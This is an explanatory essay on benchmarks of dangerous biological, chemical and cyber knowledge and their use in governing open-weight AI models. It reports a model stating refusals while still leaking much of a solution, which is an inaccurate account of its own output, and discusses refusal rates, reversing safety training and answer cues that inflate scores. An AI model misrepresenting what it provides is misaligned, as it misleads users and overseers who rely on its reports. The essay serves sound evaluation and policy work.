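# Shared benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and the governance of open-weight AI models

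## Why tests of dangerous knowledge matter for downloadable models

Dangerous-knowledge benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that measure how much an AI model knows that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or mount a cyberattack. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run them on new models and publish some of the results. Well-known examples are WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work and deliberate harm. For example, a method for making a vaccine may also help someone produce the virus.

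The benchmarks matter most for open-weight models, whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company can watch for misuse and tighten its protections later if it keeps the model on its own servers, but if it publishes the parameters, it must decide before release what the model will be able to do for anyone who uses it.

### What a developer publishes

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds to any input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, distinguishes them from the training data and the code, which developers of supposedly "open" models often keep back. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch with the weights alone, so "open-source" usually overstates what the developer has shared. But the weights are enough to run the model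 and to fine-tune it (train it further on new material), which is what matters for misuse.

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one example of an open-weight release. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded that it appeared in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. Seven companies were soon selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, and by Willison's count most charged the same as Moonshot. Such releases usually come with a licence, but licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

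Open-weight models have real benefits, and the people who worry about the risks mostly concede them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, lists several. Users can host a model privately, so that no data goes back to the provider. They can adapt it to a narrow task and build on it knowing that no provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. Open models tend to be cheap, too. A long test run that cost AISI about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost an estimated $1.19 at the list price of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. The value of these benefits to the wider economy is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specifically on open-weight models and had to reason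 from the value of open-source software.

The Centre for Future Generations says developers' reasons for openness include a belief in open science, a wish to increase demand for their other products, and the idea that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal testing misses.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies, see how people use them, ban a user or repair a safeguard that turns out to be weak. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. They also wrote, in July 2025, that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They did not find this reassuring,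 because the models were improving quickly and a first disaster would come too late to inform the decision to release the model that caused it.

### Knowledge, refusal and the service around the model

A dangerous request to a chatbot can fail for three reasons: the model does not know the answer, the model knows it but its developer trained it to refuse such requests, or the service around the model intervenes, for example by filtering the question or reply or by having a monitoring team close the account. These failures look much alike to the user, but the differences matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to publish the model's weights. A test result is of little use to them unless they know which of the three it measured.

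The biosecurity research organisation SecureBio had to separate the model from the service around it when it tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for the week. The version that SecureBio scored then refused nothing and got 52.0% on the VCT, more than any of the human experts who had taken the test. On a companion test about especially worrying human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. An evaluator who marked refusals as wrong answers would conclude that Opus 4 knew very little. SecureBio excludes refusals from the score instead, but this is unreliable when so few answers remain, because the questions a model is willing to answer may not be typical of the rest.

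A model can also reveal part of an answer while refusing to give it. On a set of protein-design tasks, the same GPT-5.5 version often said it could not help, then offered an "alternative" that contained much of the solution. In one task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks.

Other tests are designed to measure refusal. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. A model open to the general public should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Across 52 models, refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. In the three months SecureBio spent finishing the work, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because Google had added blocking at the interface that outside software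 uses to reach the model. We can't infer from that rise what Gemini knows, and Google could add such blocking to a model already in use.

An open-weight developer cannot rely on filters, monitoring and bans, because these depend on controlling access and do not apply to anyone who runs a private copy. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filters, but a determined user need not go through that company. SecureBio thinks that 149 of the BioTIER prompts should be answered for verified researchers but not for the public, and a downloaded model cannot check who is asking. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but AISI judges that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

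That leaves the model's knowledge. Every downloader gets whatever hazardous material is in the weights at release, but must at least make the effort to add anything that is absent. The most informative score for an open-weight release therefore measures what the model can do without refusals and filters, though the same score may exaggerate the danger of a closed model whose service is well guarded. Government testers already work roughly like this. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. They did not report disabling any for K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

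### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI has the best public estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 it put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. These tests would be much less urgent if the lag were years, because a dangerous ability would appear first in closed models and everyone else would have years to prepare.

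The two ends of that range come from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, with difficulty levels from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into and work through from start to finish. The cyber range that AISI reported on in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was then seven months old. AISI treats the cyber range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks and cannot always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since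 it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

In spring 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. In July it was still unclear whether open models would follow. Kimi K3, an open model tested that month, had not made a similar jump. On average, it reached step 17 of the 32-step cyber range, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

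Moonshot launched its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences than before. AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held", while the ability that anyone can download has increased. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither got through the hardest range, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten. With ten attempts each, one extra success doesn't show that either model is better, so "comparable" is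 about the strongest claim these figures support. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, and AISI warns that success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot tried to limit the model by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data before the open release. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for its predecessor, K3. The released model therefore kept more than four-fifths of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

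All of these results concern cyber tasks, and AISI says they support no inference about other abilities. Results in biology could be better or worse. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put open models 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. That range is reason enough not to apply a figure from one field to another. SecureBio writes that closed models are only around four months ahead, but its BioTIER article does not tie that number to biology or name the tests behind it.

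### From a set of questions to a developer's conduct

Developers will probably keep releasing open-weight models, whatever any one government prefers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable ones are Chinese. He argues that an American ban would only hand over the market, and that the United States should develop safer open models instead. Even if his remedy is wrong, much depends on what developers in several countries choose to do before they release a model. Supporters of shared benchmarks hope that public scores will influence that choice.

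A test of dangerous knowledge affects how developers build models only after several steps, and Moonshot's October release went through most of them. Somebody wrote the tasks, and the model scored 81%. Moonshot interpreted that score against its stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's own figures, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. Moonshot then chose how to report the results and released the weights. The last step is the effect, if any, on how Moonshot and its competitors build their next models. A fault at any step undermines the later ones. Good tasks are wasted if readers cannot tell what 81% means or if every developer ignores a clear result.

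The central proposal is for every developer to report results on one common test, so that outsiders can compare models without relying on each company's own tests. Outsiders mostly cannot make such comparisons at present. According to the Centre for Future Generations, one company may judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. Safeguards are no easier to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether they work or how they differ between models.

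*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, an essay by an independent researcher from December 2023, set out an early version of the idea. The report card would be a public website with at least two scores for each model, one for technical ability without interference from safety measures and one with those measures in place. The essay ranks the first score above the second because existing safety measures were so easy to get around. It also favours questions about benign relatives of dangerous organisms, because such questions are less likely to trigger refusals and would give away no recipes if the test leaked. Part of this now exists in a public dashboard that SecureBio opened in June 2026, which covers models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, all run under identical settings. Unlike in the proposal, an outside body does the scoring and developers have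 no duty to report anything.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight developers and found that the biology tests they reported most often were public benchmarks. Models had rapidly reached the ceiling on these benchmarks, but it was unclear what that implied for the risk of an attack. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say their organisation is trying to go beyond testing whether a model knows biology and determine whether it meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm.

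Publishing test results could also change what developers do. The 2023 essay predicted that a report card would make enforcement of safety measures more even, and SecureBio hopes its refusal tracker will encourage better measures. So far, though, what developers are known to have done is hard to attribute to any public score. Google tightened Gemini's biology refusals while SecureBio was still writing its paper, but over the same months OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 started refusing less. Moonshot cut its training data and measured the result on its own test.

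## How the questions are written and given human baselines

Most of the questions that would best measure dangerous knowledge are too dangerous to publish. Test writers have to stay close enough to the hazardous material for scores to be meaningful, without teaching it to attackers. WMDP, the VCT and a bacterial benchmark piloted in December 2025 each handle this differently. The design also affects how to interpret the results. A score of 60% is about what experts get on WMDP's biology questions, but nearly three times the experts' average on the VCT.

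### WMDP: one step away from the hazard

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a consortium of academics and technical consultants built WMDP for more than $200,000. At the time, companies and governments kept most evaluations of dangerous knowledge private, and each evaluation covered only a few routes to harm. The consortium wanted a public test that any researcher could run automatically, so it chose multiple-choice questions with four options.

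The work began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and where an AI model might help. The biology model runs from the first idea, through repeated designing, building and testing, to release. It focuses on agents that spread from person to person and could cause a pandemic. The cybersecurity model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, carrying out the attack, and keeping control afterwards. The chemistry model covers obtaining materials, making and purifying a substance, transporting it and using it.

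Coverage of these stages is uneven, partly on purpose. In the first edition, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions were about finding weaknesses and writing exploits, while only 21 were about gathering information. Li and colleagues emphasized exploits because finding a flaw in a valuable target can take skilled people years, but much less skilled people can use an exploit once somebody has packaged it. In biology, only the questions on historical attacks cover the release of pandemic agents, because Li and colleagues thought the subject too sensitive to add more. A low score is therefore no evidence of what a model knows about that stage.

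The next step was to sort knowledge by hazard. The least hazardous is textbook material, such as general biology or the basics of computer security, which every model should keep. The most hazardous is knowledge that someone could use directly in a weapon, which the consortium did not want to publish. WMDP tests the knowledge in between, which includes expert-level virology and the skills that precede research into software flaws.

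Questions from this middle band serve as proxies for the hazardous ones. Li and colleagues looked for three kinds of link between them:

- Some questions cover a precursor, meaning something a person would need to learn before the hazardous material.
- Some cover a close neighbour. Questions about chemical synthesis, for example, range from harmless to very sensitive, so the writers stayed near the boundary.
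- Others cover one component of a weapon without the rest. The writers preferred components with mainly offensive uses, because they also meant WMDP to guide the removal of knowledge from models, and removing defensive knowledge would hurt defenders.

The questions vary a lot between fields. Many of the biology questions draw on published research papers and test whether a model knows or understands them. About half of the first edition's cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret program code or captured network traffic. The chemistry questions cover each stage of the threat model as well as general facts about substances.

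At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The consortium also asked specialists to flag any questions they considered sensitive, and it dropped those immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those fields. Lawyers then helped check the set against US export controls, which restrict the transfer of weapons-related and dual-use technical information.

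The first edition of WMDP had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of one of WMDP's developers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of Meta's open-weight coding model CWM, lists 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry, which leaves 1,987 in cybersecurity. More than half of an overall WMDP score would therefore depend on cybersecurity questions, so it makes more sense to report each field separately.

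To check whether the middle band works as a proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning (further training meant to remove the hazardous knowledge). Each time, accuracy on the unpublished questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. A score on 122 questions has a margin of error of around eight percentage points, so there could be a real difference between scores described as "similar". The private questions were also written through the same process as the public ones. The check suggests that the consortium could remove its most sensitive biology questions without much changing what the test measures. It does not show whether either set predicts how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

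### The VCT: what to do when an experiment fails

WMDP mainly tests conceptual knowledge, as AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* points out. The VCT's 322 questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work, which people can struggle with even when they understand the method. They tend to learn the answers from colleagues or their own mistakes, and papers often leave them out. The difference is one of degree, since Li and colleagues also included some troubleshooting questions in WMDP.

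Dozens of virologists supplied the questions, according to a company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The policy describes the test as multimodal, meaning some questions combine text with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight developer Reflection, states that virologists also reviewed the questions and that the writers left out explicitly hazardous material. The VCT is therefore a proxy too, since it tests practical skill on ordinary laboratory problems, on the theory that the same skill would help with dangerous ones.

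The answer format is unusually strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question has four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones.

The same study gives some evidence that the VCT's answers are hard to find with a search engine. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds worked on 60 of the questions. With internet access but no AI model, they averaged 5.1%, even though they could spend up to an hour and a half on each question. The group was small, and people with better research skills might have found more answers.

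Experts averaged 22.1%. They could also search the internet, and each answered only questions from their own speciality. This makes the baseline harder to beat than one set by a random sample of virologists, because nobody loses marks for not knowing a distant subfield. The average also combines scores on different subsets of the test, while a model normally takes all of it. It is fairer to compare the model with each expert on that expert's own questions. Zhang and colleagues recall that when the VCT appeared in 2025, a leading model beat 94% of the virologists even within their own specialities.

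Many developers drop the questions with images so that they can test text-only models. Reflection gives an expert score of 21.1% for the remaining questions. This differs only slightly from the expert score on the full set, but model scores on the text-only version should still be compared with the text-only baseline.

### The Biothreat Benchmark: starting from the attacker's tasks

A benchmark's total score can mislead even if every question is good. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that fails three-quarters of the questions. If its correct answers together give fairly complete instructions for one step of an attack, the low score understates the danger. A large set may also contain ten or twenty questions that depend on the same skill, so one improvement in the model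 looks like many.

They also think WMDP concentrates too much on sophisticated threats, although attackers with little skill are more likely to try and have more to gain from a model's help. They add that earlier biological tests tend to leave out the parts of an attack that are not biology, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection.

Their alternative derives its questions from the tasks involved in an attack. Ten biosecurity specialists, whose past and present employers include the FBI and the White House science office, helped divide a bacterial attack into nine categories and 27 smaller elements. They then listed 117 tasks that would be necessary or useful to an attacker. Seven experts and eight people without technical training in biology, such as graduate students in terrorism studies, wrote questions that an attacker might ask during each task. The non-experts' role was to imitate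 attackers who would not know the technical vocabulary.

This produced 2,991 questions, which the team cut to 1,361. The reviewers discarded questions that were incomprehensible or that a person could easily answer without AI, merged near-duplicates, and set aside questions that would apply to any kind of terrorism.

The team later turned these questions into 1,010 prompts for the finished Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, keeping those that ordinary search tools could not easily answer. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the reasons into four groups: the information may not be on the web, the question needs analysis that simple searches do not provide, collecting the material could take hours, or the search gave a wrong answer. A model that saves a determined attacker a few hours matters less than one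 that supplies something the attacker could not have found.

The prompts are open-ended and have no answer key. In the December 2025 pilot, 15 specialists rated 942 answers from an open-weight model for accuracy, completeness, novelty, potential harm and how readily a typical user would accept them. The team did not name the model because it refused so rarely that publicity might have attracted misuse. It refused about 8% of the prompts, but the team had tried to minimise refusals.

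The pilot's results depend heavily on how the ratings are combined. On a ten-point scale, 87.7% of the answers scored at least 6 for accuracy, but only 42.3% did for completeness. Only 10.0% scored at least 6 on accuracy, completeness and potential harm together, and the share fell to 1.0% with a cut-off of 8. The team graded the model B+ overall by the cautious standard and A− by the more tolerant one.

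I would not put much weight on those grades.

One of the measures behind them counts an answer if it is either potentially harmful or both accurate and complete. The overall figure is 47.6%, but the figures for the nine categories range from 75.9% to 94.4%, and no average of those can be 47.6%. Either some of the figures are wrong, or the overall and category figures use different definitions.

Expert rating is also slow. Each specialist had to read 200 to 400 answers, while a computer can mark WMDP without help. If every developer recruited its own raters, differences between the raters could look like differences between the models. The team discarded ratings far from the median for an answer. It found that this barely changed the medians, but discarding them hides how often the experts disagreed.

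### Where human baselines come from

A model's score is hard to interpret unless we know how people do on the same questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a biosecurity test for models that use software tools, lists "precisely specified human baselines" among its design principles because they help show how much a new model adds to what people could already do. To specify a baseline precisely, a tester has to record who took the test, which questions they saw, how long they had, what they could consult and whether they had a reason to try hard.

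Much of this is public for the VCT. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. The experts could use any resource except AI language models and their colleagues.

Small changes in these conditions can affect scores. In the same study, novices with access to AI models averaged 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 22.2% for the experts (the study's figure for the same baseline). But the novices could take up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts. Most of them were also hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues note that this gave them little reason to cheat. It may also have given them little reason to persist with hard questions, which would lower their scores.

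The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has no human score of this kind. Its baseline is the search engine, because the team removed prompts that ordinary searching could answer. This comes closer to measuring what a model adds, but the baseline will need updating as search tools change, particularly now that many include AI-written answers.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives expert scores on WMDP of 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. Comparing these with the VCT's 22.1% does not show that the VCT is two or three times as hard, mainly because the two tests award marks so differently.

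An expert who judges any single statement correctly 80% of the time has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of getting all six statements in a VCT question right, if the judgements are independent. Someone who knows the subject well can therefore score in the twenties. Zhang and colleagues report similarly low expert scores on two related tests with the same format, 31.0% on human pathogens and 32.5% on molecular biology.

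WMDP's format pushes scores up instead. Someone who knows nothing will still get about 25% by picking one of four options at random. A standard correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the range that remains:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

For biology, this gives (0.605 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 47%, and for chemistry about 24%. The correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, but experts can often rule out an option or two. Even so, it removes a large part of the apparent gap between WMDP and the VCT.

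The corrected scores are still not comparable. WMDP's biology questions range from the history of bioterrorism to viral vectors, while experts taking the VCT answered questions matched to their speciality. The tests also measure different kinds of knowledge. It is safest to use a baseline to compare a model with people on the same questions, one field at a time. For example, a model that scores 62% on WMDP is about level with the experts in biology but far ahead of them in chemistry.

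### Chance and sampling error

Guessing rarely works on the VCT. A random choice is right about 6% of the time on a question with four statements, which has 16 possible combinations of answers, and 0.1% of the time on one with ten statements, which has 1,024. Novices with internet access scored 5.1%, which is within this range, so searching may not have helped them much.

Every score also has some sampling error, because the questions are only a sample of those the writers could have asked. If *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions, the usual 95% margin is:

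margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

CWM scored 78.1% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Here *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.781 × 0.219, or 0.171. Dividing by 1,273 and taking the square root gives 0.0116, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.023. The margin is 2.3 percentage points either way, so the plausible range is 75.8% to 80.4%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the same margin.

For a model that scores 52% on all 322 VCT questions, the same steps start with 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.250. Dividing by 322 and taking the square root gives 0.0278, for a margin of 5.5 points. The range is 46.5% to 57.5%, more than twice as wide, mostly because of the number of questions. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when specialists have to write each one.

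| Test | Questions | Score from guessing | Expert score | 95% margin on a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 25% | 60.5% | ±2.7 points |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 25% | 43.3% | ±4.9 points |
| VCT | 322 | 0.1% to 6%, depending on the question | 22.1% | ±5.5 points |

These margins matter when developers rank models. The CWM report describes CWM as the lowest scorer of four models in both biology and chemistry. In biology, it was 5.1 points behind the next model, Qwen3-Coder, which is more than sampling error would easily explain. In chemistry, the gap was 1.3 points and each score had a margin of error of more than four points, so the result gives no good reason to think that CWM has less knowledge of chemistry than Qwen3-Coder. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, since both models answered the same questions, but the published totals aren't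 enough to make one.

The novices' 5.5-point lead over the experts on the VCT is similarly uncertain. The study used only 60 of the questions, with two participants answering each. Even if we count those as 120 independent answers, the margin of error on the novices' score is about eight points.

The formula also assumes that questions are independent. If Ackerman and colleagues are right that many questions can depend on one skill, a test has fewer independent questions than it appears to, and the true margin is wider. The margin does not account for errors in the answer key, the effect of rewording a prompt, or doubt about whether the test measures danger at all.

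### Keeping questions back

Test makers withhold questions because the material might help an attacker and because a model might learn the answers in training. A model may already have seen the answers even when a test is new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model might recognise a fact without understanding it.

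People can find published answers too. During the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants came across questions from two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They had given every test a code name to make cheating harder, and the participants had agreed to keep the questions confidential.

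The three benchmarks differ in how much they make public. WMDP publishes everything except the questions its reviewers removed. The VCT's questions are confidential. Ackerman and colleagues publish their broad categories but give the ordered list of 117 tasks only to vetted users, because it could serve as a plan for an attack.

Because the bacterial benchmark has no answer key that an attacker could use, its prompts can name the bacteria that biosecurity specialists worry about most. Other tests often substitute safer relatives, as the 2023 report-card essay recommended. Ackerman and colleagues think this substitution can mislead. Less has been published about laboratory work with a notorious pathogen than with a common one, but more about its history as a weapon, so a model may know either more or less about the notorious one.

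Secrecy makes a test harder to check. Outside researchers can check each WMDP question for mistakes, which is partly why the benchmark was published. The VCT is confidential, so they have to rely much more on the people who wrote and reviewed its questions, and a developer needs access to the questions before it can report a score.

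## What a score does and does not show about real danger

A narrow margin of error means that a score would change little with a different sample of similar questions, but the score may still have little to do with danger. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can say with confidence whether a model increases biological risk without both a sound account of how the harm would occur and a robust way to test it.

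Sets of questions are at best one part of a test of real danger, and their scores can be too high or too low. Guessable answers and leaked questions cast doubt on high scores because they make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. A low score is also doubtful, since refusals, clumsy prompts and missing tools make a model look less capable than it is.

### Answers that give themselves away

Someone who picks the longest of the four options on every WMDP biology question, without reading the questions, will score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing and 60.5% for experts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found this while looking for a reliable way to measure whether removing hazardous biology from a model's training data had worked (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). The longest option is probably correct so often because question writers qualify the right answer more carefully than the wrong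 ones.

Three open-weight models were then shown WMDP's answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. All three models were right on the same 405 questions, 32% of the set. If each had guessed independently at its own success rate, all three would have been right on only about 180. The options for some questions evidently contain cues that quite different models pick up.

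O'Brien and colleagues repaired the set in two ways. The first version drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second has 1,076 questions and hides the options from the model so that it cannot compare them. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This method doesn't work for questions with answers like "all of the above", so the researchers removed 197 questions.

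Scores fell a good deal on the first repaired set. The team trained the three small models itself, one on ordinary data and two on data with hazardous biology filtered out.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

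After the standard correction for guessing, the unfiltered model's score drops from about 37% on the full set to 24% on the repaired one, so about a third of its apparent knowledge disappears. The stronger filter also looks slightly better than the weaker one on the full set but slightly worse on the repaired one. Both differences are small enough to be noise, but a developer who had seen only the full set could easily have concluded that the stronger filter worked better.

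Some of the 405 guessable questions still require some knowledge of biology, because only one of the four options is a true statement about it. The table supports this reading, since the stronger filter cut scores on these questions by 24 points, far more than on the others. Lack of practice with multiple-choice tests is unlikely to explain the fall. When O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained only about two points on the repaired set.

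Dropping the guessable questions removes some real evidence of knowledge and leaves a harder test. The experts' 60.5% score comes from the original questions, so it is too high a baseline for a model tested only on the repaired ones.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology papers that an AI model had rewritten to be wrong. They expected the models' WMDP scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The models could not have learned correct facts from false documents, and the researchers suspect that the text made them more attuned to biological language and so better at exploiting cues in the questions. A rise of a few points on WMDP therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has learned anything dangerous.

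The VCT seems less vulnerable to shortcuts. SecureBio has written a second version, VCT-v2, that is harder to game. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on both versions. If the model had gained many marks through shortcuts on the original, its score should have dropped on VCT-v2, unless the new version is easier in other respects.

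### Questions that a model has already seen

A model's training data may also include the test itself or discussions of its answers. This becomes more likely as a public benchmark gets older, and it is hard for outsiders to rule out because developers rarely publish what they trained on.

One recent example is GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from earlier in the autumn. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI was worried about contamination and built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra still did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorization therefore cannot explain all of its lead. But with only 20 flaws, each one is worth five points, and the new set will become less reliable as later models train on write-ups of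 the same flaws.

Cyber testers can refresh their tests easily, because researchers disclose new flaws all the time. Biology testers need either experts to write new questions or experimental results that nobody has published. OpenAI tried using unpublished results to test GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of the test, Bio-Probe, which uses 21 private experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely it is to support a given hypothesis. Contamination is much less of a concern with private results, but 21 is a small sample, and each result stops being useful when its owner publishes it.

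SecureBio instead keeps the questions in several of its biology tests confidential, like those of the VCT. However, Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio now licenses its tests to several leading AI companies. The secrecy depends on those companies keeping the questions out of their training data, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

### Scores at the end of 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the VCT, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored about three points lower, and GPT-5.5 scored about nine points lower in April. A chart in SecureBio's report shows Claude Opus 5.5 at about the same level as GPT-6.2 Astra.

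The other results were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers especially worrying viruses. It did worse than earlier models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio had measured GPT-5.5 at 64.7%, 56.2% and 53.2% on these three tests. These results support SecureBio's view that there was no distinct jump in biological ability.

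The model is clearly better than the experts on these questions, but scoring nearly three times as high doesn't mean it knows three times as much, because the VCT's strict marking exaggerates differences in knowledge. If every question had six statements and each judgement were independent, a test-taker would score 61% by judging about 92% of the statements correctly, and 21.6% by judging about 77% correctly.

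These scores also leave out refused answers, so a member of the public using OpenAI's own service would get less help than they suggest.

A test stops separating models when most of them score close to full marks. By June 2025, when Epoch AI published its review, leading models had largely saturated parts of LAB-Bench (a test of biology research skills) and parts of WMDP, two of the three public benchmarks that developers reported most often. They had not largely saturated the third, the VCT.

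Epoch also questioned what LAB-Bench and WMDP measured. Epoch's reviewers thought many WMDP questions resembled science-quiz questions. One part of LAB-Bench inserts artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and tests whether the model can find them, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Epoch considered the VCT much more informative because it tests practical knowledge that people rarely write down.

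Saturation, when models score near a benchmark's maximum, can hide large differences in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on short and long cyber tasks. On short network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, which makes them look almost equal. On long, multi-step scenarios, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

Models can still score higher on the VCT, but a developer who planned to take extra precautions once a model matched human experts would have had to start in 2025. Developers also cannot tell from the test how far a model must surpass the experts before the danger changes.

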